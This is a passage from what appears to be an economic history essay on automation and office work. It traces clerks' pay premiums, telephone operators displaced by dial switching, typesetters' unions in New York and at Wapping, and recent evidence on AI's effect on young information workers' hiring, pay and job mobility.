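Goldin and Katz attribute the lasting loss mainly to schools. The supply of high school graduates relative to other workers grew by 16% between 1890 and 1910, then slightly more than doubled by 1930, rising 40% in the 1910s and 50% in the 1920s. New limits on immigration also made less-educated workers scarcer, but account for only an eighth of the change in relative supply. The premium stopped falling in the 1930s because manufacturers had begun to want high school graduates too. Makers of aircraft, electrical machinery and other new products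 hired them even for manual jobs.

### Schools or machines?

The effects of schools and office machines are hard to separate because both lower a job's pay by letting more people compete for it. Schools train more people to do the job, and machines take over the hardest part so that less capable people can do the rest.

Goldin tested whether machines had caused the fall in office workers' pay premium by comparing typists with bookkeepers. A typist in 1925 used much the same machine as a typist in 1895, but adding machines had replaced one of the bookkeeper's most valuable skills. If machines had caused the fall, bookkeepers should have lost much more than typists, but the premium fell about equally across office occupations. Goldin concludes that machines played a small part at most, and that they increased the demand for clerks by letting people with an ordinary education do work that had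 required unusual ability.

This comparison is good evidence but not conclusive. People who could no longer earn a high salary adding columns of figures might have become typists, and their competition would have lowered typists' pay too.

British offices had typewriters and adding machines long before most British children had a secondary education. Parliament made state secondary schooling free in 1944, and the pay premium for clerical work fell sharply in the 1950s. If machines had been the main cause, the premium should have fallen decades earlier, as it did in America.

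But British writers had reported a decline before then. Francis Klingender, a Marxist, argued in *The Condition of Clerical Labour in Britain* (1935) that machines and wider education had turned clerks into proletarians, and that they differed from manual workers mainly in denying that they were proletarians. He was writing just after the worst of the depression, when many clerks feared for their jobs, so he may have mistaken a slump for a permanent change. Lockwood agreed that the pay advantage had largely gone by the 1950s, when an average clerk earned about as much as an average manual worker. But he pointed out that clerks still had safer jobs, better pensions and more chance of promotion. They also worked near managers rather than among hundreds of other workers, so comparing pay alone exaggerates how far clerks had fallen.

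Schooling seems the better explanation for the timing in both countries. A later study of America, *The Race between Education and Technology* (Goldin and Katz, 2007), credits the growth of high schools with a key role in narrowing pay gaps between more and less educated workers from 1915 to 1980. It adds that institutional factors mattered at times, especially in the 1940s.

### When office jobs began to disappear

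American clerks had lost much of their pay advantage by the 1920s, but office jobs kept growing in number for another half century. Office and administrative support work peaked in 1980 at 12.7% of American employment and had fallen to 6.8% by 2022. Secretaries and administrative assistants now make up about the same share of the workforce as in 1920.

Deming attributes the decline to the personal computer. Unlike the typewriter, which had lowered the cost of a clerk's work, the computer often removed the need for the clerk. A typist had to retype a page to change a sentence, and a filing clerk could put a paper document in only one place. With a computer, a manager can correct, copy and search for a document without either of them.

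*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, gives the standard account of which jobs computers affect. It argues that computers replace workers in routine work, which follows rules explicit enough for a programmer to write down, and make workers more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and dealing with other people. Much office work was routine in this sense even when it required training. A payroll clerk may need months to learn rules that a computer can follow once programmed.

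Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, measured the change by comparing official descriptions of American occupations from 1977 and 2018. Routine tasks fell from 50% to 32% of the tasks listed. About two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with a sixth of those that employers added. Employment in routine occupations fell, as the 2003 account predicts, but pay often rose, which is harder to explain.

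### Automating the easy part or the hard part

Two kinds of clerk illustrate the puzzle. Both did a great deal of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it.

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Typical hourly pay in 1980 | Typical hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

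Adjusted for inflation, bookkeepers' pay rose 39% while their numbers fell 31%. Inventory clerks' pay fell 13%, but their numbers nearly tripled.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left for people. Computers took over the easier part of an accounting clerk's job, such as recording transactions, and left problems that require specialised knowledge. Fewer people can do this remaining work well, so it pays more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder part, such as calculating prices and checking stock against specifications. The remaining work of counting, weighing and shelving needs little training, so many more people can do it.

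The model depends on the assumption that a worker must be able to do every task in a job that machines do not do. Suppose that workers' expertise is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that each task has a difficulty on the same scale, and that people can do any task up to their own level. If the hardest task in a job is at 0.6, 40% of workers are qualified. When machines improve enough to do tasks up to 0.5, still only 40% of workers can do the hardest task, but each produces more because machines handle the easier ones, so pay can rise. When machines reach 0.6, only tasks that need no expertise are left, and anybody can do the job. New workers enter it, and pay falls to the level of other unskilled work. In this model, workers may gain from automation for years and then lose their pay advantage when machines can do the hardest task.

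Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They measured expertise by the vocabulary of task descriptions, so that the measure did not depend on anyone's opinion of a job. A task counted as more expert if its description contained uncommon words that belong to a particular field. Between 1980 and 2018, an increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with 18% higher pay, and an increase of 0.1 standard deviations went with about 5% fewer workers.

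Other changes may account for some of this. Firms may need only a limited amount of bookkeeping, so higher productivity would reduce the number of bookkeepers they employ even if plenty of people were qualified. Average pay also rises when the least skilled bookkeepers leave, even if nobody who stays gets a raise. Autor and Thompson acknowledge both possibilities but could not separate the effect of these departures on average pay from changes in pay for those who stayed.

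The theory also assumes that every job contains some work that machines cannot do. When Autor and Thompson considered the loss of routine tasks alone, the predicted effect on employment was clear only after they left out four occupations that had almost disappeared, including telephone operators. They also had to exclude typists and bank tellers because all the tasks in those jobs were routine. The theory is therefore least useful for the office jobs that machines could take over completely.

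The early history of office work fits the model better. Adding machines did the hard part of some clerks' work, and as more people became able to do the rest, pay fell and employment grew. But high schools also made more people able to do office work, so this history does not show how much of the fall in pay was due to machines.

### What happened to telephone operators

Before dial telephones, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this job. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which ran most of the network, wanted high school graduates with quick hands, clear handwriting and a pleasant voice. The work was tiring, and as many as 40% of operators left each year, but it paid better than most other jobs open to young women.

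AT&T automated mainly because manual switching became too complicated as the network grew. There are 4,950 possible connections among 100 subscribers and almost 50 million among 10,000. In the late 1910s the company's local subsidiaries began installing equipment that let callers connect themselves by turning a dial. Preparations took two or three years, but the final changeover took minutes and, in cities of fewer than 100,000 people, usually affected every subscriber at once. About a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

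Cities switched at different times, often for reasons unrelated to the local job market. Lawrence, a Massachusetts mill town, changed to dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates in company records and thousands of newspaper articles. They compared 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. The comparison adjusts for population because larger cities tended to switch earlier.

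The number of young telephone operators fell by 50 to 80% as soon as a city switched to automatic dialling. AT&T still needed people for long-distance calls and enquiries, but this work was harder and went mostly to older, more experienced women.

To find out what happened to the women who lost their jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross traced more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. Most women changed their names when they married, which made them hard to trace, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had compiled online. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in her neighbourhood, and compared cities that switched with cities that did not.

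Operators in cities that replaced manual exchanges were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a fall of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women who were still working had moved into occupations that typically paid about 5% less than those of operators in cities that kept manual exchanges. This figure is based on the usual pay in each occupation, so it misses pay cuts among women who stayed in the same occupation.

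A smaller survey by the US Department of Labor's Women's Bureau followed 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, in places such as shops, offices and factories. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were about as likely to have a job as young women elsewhere, but they did different work.

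| Occupation | Change in its share of young women's jobs, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |

The increases in other jobs add up to almost exactly the loss of operator jobs. Typists earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less, and women under 21 were the most likely to end up in restaurants. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small fall in employment or a change in pay of up to 10% in either direction.

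Other employers took on many more young women. Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the additional secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Some doctors and lawyers may have wanted a stenographer for years but could not compete with the telephone company for staff. Feigenbaum and Gross also considered whether businesses hired more because dial telephones had made them more productive, but the time saved was less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone.

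Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, find that new kinds of work can create new expertise that commands higher pay. The typists' jobs may have created such expertise, but waitressing probably did not. Displaced women also could not always find new jobs. Where the early years of the Depression were worst, young women's employment fell after a switch to dial telephone service because other employers were not hiring.

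### Who gained from cheaper office work

Employers could hire a clerk for much less, relative to a factory worker, in 1930 than in 1900. The pay figures do not show whether employers kept the saving as profit or had to pass it on in lower prices. In a competitive business such as retailing, customers probably received a good part of it. Telephone subscribers got no price cut when dial service put operators out of work, because AT&T had few rivals and usually obtained permission to raise its rates at the same time, citing the cost of the equipment. Rates might have risen even without dial service, because manual service was becoming more expensive as the network grew.

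Managers kept far more of their pay advantage than clerks did. In 1909 supervisors and managers made up a quarter of the men in manufacturing offices and earned about 4.35 times as much as male production workers. If they were still a quarter of the office men in 1939, the figures for men imply that they earned about 3.3 times as much. By then ordinary male clerks had almost no advantage left. Since 1980 managerial, professional and technical jobs have grown about as fast as clerical jobs have declined.

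Among workers, women who entered offices gained the most. A female typist earned 110% more than a woman in a factory in 1895 and still earned 65% more in 1939, when far more women could get such a job. The premium fell partly because more people could compete for these jobs. Male clerks lost an advantage that had depended on most people's lack of schooling, while many daughters of manual workers moved into cleaner and better-paid work than their mothers had done.

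These gains did not reach everyone. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, by which time most of its telephones had dials.

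## Whether organisation protected clerks and typesetters

Newspaper typesetters, unlike most clerks, could stop an employer from hiring someone cheaper, because a strike would lose the publisher income it could not recover. Every evening they turned the day's articles and advertisements into columns of metal type, mostly on Linotypes, keyboard machines that cast a whole line at once. The presses could not start until they had finished. A daily paper can't sell from stock during a strike and catch up afterwards, as a car maker can, because few people buy yesterday's news and no shop will pay to advertise a sale that is over. Meanwhile the publisher still owes rent, interest and many salaries.

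Suppose a newspaper takes in 100 a day and has costs of 50 besides its typesetters' wages. During a strike, 20 of those costs continue, and the typesetters could earn 10 between them elsewhere. The publisher has 50 left before paying the typesetters if there is an agreement and loses 20 if there isn't, so the two sides gain 50 + 20 − 10 = 60 by agreeing. If they split this equally, each is 30 better off than without an agreement, which gives the typesetters 40 and the publisher 10. Now suppose that typists with a computer can do the work for 10. The publisher can keep 40 without the typesetters, so no gain is left to split. The typesetters' pay falls from 40 to 10, which makes keeping the computer out worth three-quarters of their wages.

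### The New York bargain of 1974

Typographical Union No. 6, known as Big Six, set the type for New York's daily papers. Its strike of 1962–63 shut them for 114 days and, according to Time's *Newspapers*, hastened the closure of the Mirror. The strike was also risky for the union, because printers lose their jobs when a newspaper closes.

Publishers had long looked for a way to do without the union. In the late 1940s, Time's *The Press* column reported, the New York Times hired 350 typists and other extra staff, at an estimated $20,000 a week, to rehearse for a strike. Using Vari-Type machines, a kind of typewriter, they produced only a few hundred copies of a 48-page paper. Computers seemed likely to do the same thing cheaply. The Times first planned to adopt them in 1964, but in 1965 the publishers bargained away their right to new automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were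 Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. Paying typesetters for work that was thrown away is another sign of how much control the union had.

The printers' union, Big Six, was willing to accept automation, but at a high price. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half the wage savings. The paper's owner, Dorothy Schiff, refused to pay anything while the Post was in financial trouble, and gave up the computer, as Time's *Unions* recounts. In 1970 the printers won wage increases of 42% over three years at the Times, according to *The Old 'Gray Lady' Gets a Face-Lifting*, just as the paper's profits began to fall.

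The printers' position weakened suddenly in May 1974, when a dispute stopped their work at the Daily News and the paper found it could print two million copies a day without them. The dispute is usually called a strike, though the caption to a set of press photographs, Tamiment Library's *New York Daily News Printers Locked Out, 42nd Street and 3rd Avenue*, describes a lockout.

Less than three months later, on 29 July, the union and the publishers agreed to an eleven-year contract. The papers could automate typesetting completely. In return, they guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Time's *The Press* reported that members approved the agreement by 1,009 votes to 41. The Times still had 160 Linotypes, and last used them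 for the issue of 2 July 1978.

The publishers would have risked a long and expensive fight if they had tried to break the union instead, whereas the cost of the guarantees would shrink each year as printers retired. The existing printers gained most, since they kept their pay after the papers no longer needed their skill. People who might have entered the trade later got nothing and had no vote on the contract.

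Workers can also sell a job guarantee. In Detroit, a later contract offered early retirement to about 90 workers who had lifetime job guarantees. According to the CWA, the union the typographers eventually joined, the offer included a lump sum of $70,000 for each worker.

### The move to Wapping

British newspaper unions had even more control over the work. The National Graphical Association (NGA) and the larger Society of Graphical and Allied Trades (SOGAT) decided who filled every vacancy outside journalism, how many production staff worked each shift and who could do which task. In 1978–79 their members held out for a year at Times Newspapers, partly against a plan to let journalists type articles directly into the typesetting system. Blissett recounts in *Fatally Divided?* that they won and that the owner soon sold the papers to Rupert Murdoch.

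By 1985 Murdoch's company, News International, was equipping a new plant at Wapping in east London. It told the unions that the plant was mainly for a new paper, while secretly negotiating with the electricians' union for a different workforce. In September someone smuggled out a trial copy of The Sun printed there. A committee of machine-room workers recommended a 24-hour strike, but their members voted against it by 520 to 306. The company then demanded an end to closed shops and strikes, and sole control over staffing and technology.

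In January 1986 SOGAT's members at News International voted to strike by 3,534 to 52, and the NGA's by 843 to 117. The strike began on 24 January, and the next day the company dismissed all of the roughly 5,500 strikers. Its lawyers had advised that under the Employment Act of 1982 it could avoid redundancy payments by dismissing all of them.

The unions could no longer stop News International from printing, so they tried to block deliveries. The rail unions had promised to help the strikers, but the company had switched from trains to lorries. Pickets delayed the lorries badly in the first weeks. Murdoch then spoke to the prime minister and the home secretary, who assured him that the police would get the papers out on time. Police closed roads around the plant and sent hundreds, sometimes thousands, of officers in riot gear. On 3 May, charges by mounted police injured more than 250 demonstrators.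 Hackney Museum's *The Wapping Dispute (1986-1987)* records 1,262 arrests and 410 injuries to police over the whole dispute.

SOGAT also told its members at newspaper wholesalers not to handle the company's papers. Laws passed in the early 1980s had made this kind of action against other employers unlawful. On 10 February 1986 the High Court fined the union £25,000 and seized all its assets, including its branches' money. SOGAT called off the boycott in May to get its funds back.

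News International twice offered a settlement. The first offer included redundancy pay, the company's old premises and printing equipment in Gray's Inn Road, and permission for strikers to apply for work at Wapping. The company promised only to review union recognition after a year. SOGAT's members rejected this offer by 2,081 to 1,415, and a slightly better second offer by 2,372 to 960. By the autumn the union had spent more than £3 million. Its full membership voted against paying an extra 58p a week for six months to continue the dispute, and in February 1987 the leaders ended it without another vote by the strikers. The company then carried out its last offer, so the workers it had dismissed received some compensation.

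According to *The Wapping Dispute*, published by the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, 670 new printers at Wapping did the work of 6,800 people in Fleet Street. Most other national publishers soon withdrew recognition from the print unions too and cut thousands of jobs.

Blissett, a former union officer, argues that the unions could have avoided such a complete defeat. Murdoch had borrowed heavily to buy the film company Twentieth Century Fox and could not have survived a long loss of income from his British papers. Managers told Blissett that if the printers had walked out in September 1985, the company would have offered to move staff to Wapping and continue to recognise the unions. He blames personal hatreds among union leaders for much of the failure to act. The interviews took place roughly ten to twenty years later, when everyone knew how the dispute had ended, so his account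 of what the company would have done is uncertain. But the wholesalers' boycott worked in Glasgow, Liverpool and London, which supports his view that the unions still had some power in early 1986.

Even Blissett accepts that the new technology would have eliminated many jobs. He compares Wapping with Murdoch's Australian company, which introduced similar changes by negotiation. The union there kept its recognition and won large payments for members who left voluntarily.

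The law explains only part of the difference between New York and London, since American employers could also replace strikers permanently in a dispute over pay. Timing seems to have mattered more. Big Six traded its control for concessions while the publishers still had reason to offer them. The London printers went on strike after News International already had a plant and a workforce that could produce its newspapers without them.

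### Clerks and the collar line

The strikers at Wapping included clerical staff, but clerks have rarely been able to stop production by themselves and have depended more on laws and votes. In *Angestellte zwischen Faschismus und Demokratie* (1977), the German historian Jürgen Kocka compared American office workers, sales staff and technical draughtsmen between 1890 and 1940 with their German counterparts. He found that their economic positions had developed similarly but their politics had differed. In Germany, many salaried employees kept their distance from the labour movement, and Kocka thought they were especially open to the Nazis. In America, they tended to support Roosevelt's New Deal, as manual workers did.

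Kocka called the boundary between office and manual workers the collar line, and argued that German law and history had made it unusually sharp. A 1911 law gave salaried employees their own pension scheme, with better terms than manual workers had. This gave clerks a privilege to defend and a reason to organise separately. The line also reflected older divisions, especially the prestige of state officials, whom many clerks took as their model. American clerks had no comparable legal status to protect and faced no large socialist movement that might threaten their position.

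In the 1980s the historian Geoff Eley made the main criticism of this kind of explanation, that it relies too much on pre-industrial traditions and too little on Germany's crises after 1918. The economic pressures also differed more than Kocka's comparison allows. American clerks lost much of their advantage over factory workers, while many German officials and employees lost half of what their salaries could buy, and often their savings. The political contrast may be smaller too, since later estimates suggest that employed German white-collar workers voted Nazi at only about the national rate.

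Kocka's argument is strongest as a claim about organisation. Clerks who organise to keep a higher status than manual workers will find it hard to join them in a strike or a party, even when both groups work for the same employer.

### Those who lose their jobs and those who stay

Modern surveys can follow the same person for years, which no study of the 1930s could do. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) uses such surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to study routine workers in offices and factories, who still make up 25 to 30% of the workforce in rich democracies. Kurer wanted to separate the effect of losing a job from that of keeping one in a shrinking occupation.

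Past troubles can affect both a person's next job and their vote, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the job change. Someone whose hours fell last year may be more likely to lose the job this year, and may already have changed parties. Kurer therefore gave more weight to people whose careers had taken a turn that their earlier history made unlikely. After this weighting, those who stayed in routine work and those who left it by different paths had similar measured histories, so he could compare their votes. The method cannot correct for differences that the surveys did not record.

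Kurer found that fear of relative decline, rather than unemployment or poverty, increased support for right-wing populist parties. People who kept routine jobs became more receptive to conservative and nostalgic appeals. Those who lost their jobs were more likely to make economic demands, such as better social protection.

Many workers stay in routine jobs. Writing on LSE Blogs, Kurer and the political scientist Bruno Palier explain that routine work shrinks mostly because employers hire fewer replacements for people who retire or leave, and that only a minority of routine workers become unemployed. Those who stay usually have permanent contracts and reasonable pay, but they see more highly skilled workers pull ahead of them. Kurer and Palier describe an analysis that found support for the radical right was highest among people whose jobs were at high risk of automation and whose income just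 lasted the month or fell slightly short.

According to *Dualization and electoral realignment*, unemployment and insecure contracts are most common among service workers, who respond mainly by not voting. Right-wing populist parties gain more support from manufacturing workers, who are better protected but fear decline. The people with the strongest claim to compensation may therefore have the least influence on elections. However, the two groups work in different industries, so insecurity may not be the only reason for the difference in turnout.

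Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* reports that when one partner in a household has a high risk of unemployment, both become more likely to support the far right.

These votes have done little to restore the workers' position. Kurer and Palier argue that the radical right acknowledges workers' fears but offers almost no concrete remedy. Mainstream parties can offer benefits or training, but neither restores lost social status.

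### Whether graduates respond in the same way

Researchers have recently examined whether professionals who feel threatened by technology will move to the political right, as routine workers have. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) uses a late-2022 survey of 27 countries. About a third of people with higher education thought that a robot, software or AI would probably replace them within five years, about the same share as among everyone else. Graduates who thought so were about 3 percentage points more likely than other graduates to support a right-wing populist party. Among people without higher education, feeling vulnerable made no clear difference.

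Knotz used a single round of the survey, so general pessimism might explain both the fear and the vote. The survey ended just before ChatGPT was released.

Researchers who classify jobs by how much of the work AI can do disagree about how this exposure affects political support. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* covers 26 European countries and finds more support for the radical right in exposed occupations, which it attributes to falling trust in politics and to workers blaming immigrants for the effects of technology. In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2026) finds that people in exposed occupations in western Europe are less likely to support the populist right, the left or redistribution, and more likely to support the mainstream right. His explanation is that they expect AI to raise their earnings. An occupation can be highly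 exposed because AI replaces its members or because it helps them, so these measures may combine people with opposite interests.

Inglese (2025), in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, followed British students and graduates before and after the release of ChatGPT, and compared fields of study with better and worse job prospects. In two of his three measures, greater exposure increased support for redistribution, but only by 0.02 to 0.03 points on a five-point scale. He found no shift towards Reform UK, the main right-wing populist party. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey in four countries, likewise finds that workers who feel threatened by AI want more redistribution, whether they work mainly for money or value the work itself.

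AI can also change votes by creating jobs. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, estimate that strong local demand for AI workers raised the Democratic vote in American counties by 3.4 percentage points between 2020 and 2024. They attribute this partly to moderate voters, who rewarded the party in office for a good local economy, and partly to the arrival of educated workers. The estimate is surprisingly large for a rise of only about 0.1% in the share of AI vacancies. Votes cast during a hiring boom are also weak evidence of how people vote when their own jobs disappear.

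These studies give no good reason to expect threatened graduates to act as one political group. Some want more redistribution and a few turn to the populist right, while those who expect to gain from AI have reason to oppose both.

### Power, compensation or delay

In New York, the typesetters' union won a delay and, as compensation, guarantees that protected its members for the rest of their careers. The New York Times printed its last issue set on Linotypes fourteen years after it first planned computer typesetting, though some of that delay would have happened anyway because the early computers were less capable. Once the papers could set type without its members, the union lost the bargaining power it would have needed to protect younger workers. In London, the unions also delayed the change for years, but then lost both the jobs and their recognition by employers.

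A better test would compare newspapers that could buy the same equipment but had unions of different strength. American papers would suit this comparison well, because some had broken their unions by the 1960s while others still had to bargain. Historians would need to know when each paper automated, what its existing typesetters earned over the next fifteen years, and what it paid the people it later hired to prepare pages.

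| What the union achieved | Date of automation | Existing typesetters afterwards | People hired afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It preserved its power | Early or late | Better off than at non-union papers | Also better off |
| It won compensation | Early or late | Better off | No better off |
| It only delayed the loss | Later than at non-union papers | No better off | No better off |

The pay of people hired afterwards is the most useful of these figures, because a guarantee for existing members can look like lasting union power until those members retire. The same comparison would work for clerks, for example between unionised and non-union offices of similar size that installed the same computers.

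## Whether AI has weakened information workers so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by late 2026 employers had had four years to replace information workers with AI that could write, program and answer customers. There is no sign of mass dismissals, but fewer young people are entering the occupations where AI can do the most work. Pay may not change in step with employment, and workers can lose bargaining power even when both hold steady.

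### Fewer openings for the young

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in 2025, now includes data through June 2026. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, or how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025.

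Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Employers were hiring fewer young workers, not dismissing them more often. Young workers' employment declined most steeply in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's model Claude, but held up where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

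Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI heavily had about as many employees as other firms.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger estimate, which covers American white-collar workers of all ages. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–19 trend had continued, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall depends on the choice of trend line, and the researchers think that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

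The same doubts apply to the payroll study. Among young workers, exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed early in the pandemic and have lost about 30 since. Thirteen of those 30 points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 came after November 2022. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites research that found job postings in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT appeared, when interest rates rose. However, the gap kept widening after rates peaked, and the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI.

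Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI shrinks from 18 points to 9. Perhaps graduates' jobs weakened for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or perhaps AI hurts graduates in particular because it is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. In the second case, this comparison hides part of AI's effect.

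The payroll sample also seems to exaggerate the national change. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a representative government survey, and a 2-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial firms, at 23 and 21 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster than other jobs among young people. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses another government survey and finds a relative shortfall of about an eighth after subtracting the change among older workers, although the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed.

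### Why the studies disagree

The main evidence that AI has not weakened information workers comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, chatbots had changed earnings and hours by no more than 2% in either direction, even for daily users.

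As in America, fewer young people in Denmark entered occupations exposed to AI. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not, so Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that chatbot adoption did not drive the decline.

This result is less contradictory than it looks, because the Danish and American methods make different comparisons. If one bank buys a chatbot and its rival does not, but both cut junior hiring by a fifth because they expect AI to do such work soon, a comparison of the two banks shows no effect. A comparison of junior bankers with junior nurses shows a large one, but it would show the same if high interest rates had caused the cuts. The Danish method therefore misses any effect that AI has on adopters and non-adopters alike, just as the comparison of German cities missed what savers had lost everywhere in 1923. The American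 method picks up such effects, but also many that have nothing to do with AI.

The Danish records also end eighteen months before the American ones. They cover a period when most people used AI as a chatbot rather than as an agent that could finish a long task alone, so they are good evidence about chatbots but weak evidence about the AI that employers could buy in 2026.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, even counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. But a graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a restaurant does not count as unemployed. Similarly, after dial telephones arrived, young women who might have become operators were as likely to have a job as before, but more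 of them waited tables.

Unemployment in the whole economy is also low. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that it fell to 4% in November 2026, when employers cut 6,000 jobs instead of adding the expected 90,000. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment. All this makes it reasonable to believe that AI has reduced openings for young people in some office industries, though nobody has yet shown how much of the 19% gap it caused.

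### Pay in exposed jobs

The evidence on pay is more divided. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) study American industries that employ many information workers, such as finance and professional services. They find that since ChatGPT's release, pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure to generative AI has fallen relative to pay in one at the 10th, with no clear change in employment. The relative fall in pay was largest in junior positions, where it affected workers over 40 as well as young ones.

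The investment firm Apollo reached a similar conclusion. According to The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*, the gap was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and zero in the highest-paid quarter. But the Dallas Fed, one of America's regional central banks, found no relationship between exposure to AI and wage growth.

| Source | Pay measured | Relative change in exposed jobs |
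|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | Median hourly pay in US information-heavy industries, 2025 | 4.9% lower |
| Azar and colleagues | Pay advertised in job postings, 2026 | 8.7% lower |
| Azar and colleagues | Estimated starting pay, 2026 | 10.8% lower |
| The Next Web, on Apollo | Pay in 321 US occupations after 2023 | 6.7% slower growth |
| Dallas Fed | Wage growth in 205 US occupations since autumn 2022 | None |
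| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Base pay of US employees, to June 2026 | Little difference |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings of Danish chatbot users, December 2024 | Less than 2% either way |

Some of this disagreement arises because the researchers measured different workers' pay. An employer can offer new recruits less without cutting anyone's salary, so starting pay should fall before average pay does. Average pay can even rise when a firm stops hiring lower-paid juniors. This may be one reason weekly wages in computer systems design rose 16.7% from autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally, while the industry's employment lagged.

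But the findings on starting pay conflict. Azar and colleagues find a large relative fall, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no obvious relationship between exposure to AI and what young recruits earn. The first finding relies partly on estimates from job titles and self-reported salaries, though advertised pay, which needs no such estimates, fell nearly as much. The second uses payroll data but leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Pay for junior information work may have begun to slip, but this will remain uncertain until someone reconciles the two findings.

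### Fewer moves to better jobs

Azar and colleagues also found that in highly exposed occupations, the yearly rate at which people moved straight to another employer fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to barely exposed ones, more than a quarter of its earlier level. The decline appeared in every age group and at every level of seniority. People were no more likely to leave for long spells without work. More of them stayed with their employers, apparently because they had fewer jobs to move to.

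Workers who are less able to leave have less power over pay. Azar and colleagues estimate that a 1% cut in the advertised wage raises the rate at which workers leave by about 2.27% on average, and that this response has weakened in highly exposed jobs. In the standard textbook model, an employer pays a share of what the worker's output is worth equal to

η ÷ (1 + η),

where η is roughly twice that response. At 2.27, η is 4.54 and the worker gets 82%. Suppose AI weakened the response by a quarter, to 1.70. The worker would get 77%, a pay cut of about 6%, even if the work was worth as much as before and the employer had bought no AI at all. This is the clerk's position in the earlier bargaining example, with a worse outside option.

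Hiring has slowed across the American economy, so job changes would have become rarer even without AI. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reports that workers quit about as often as in the mid-2010s and that wages no longer grow faster than prices. Azar and colleagues partly account for this slowdown by comparing occupations within the same firm and year, which removes the effects of anything that affected the whole firm. Danish chatbot users changed occupation more often than other workers, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster. They were too few to raise the average, and people who take up new tools early may be unusually ambitious. Even so, a worker's bargaining power evidently depends on whether AI opens or closes other occupations to them.

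### What workers and students expect

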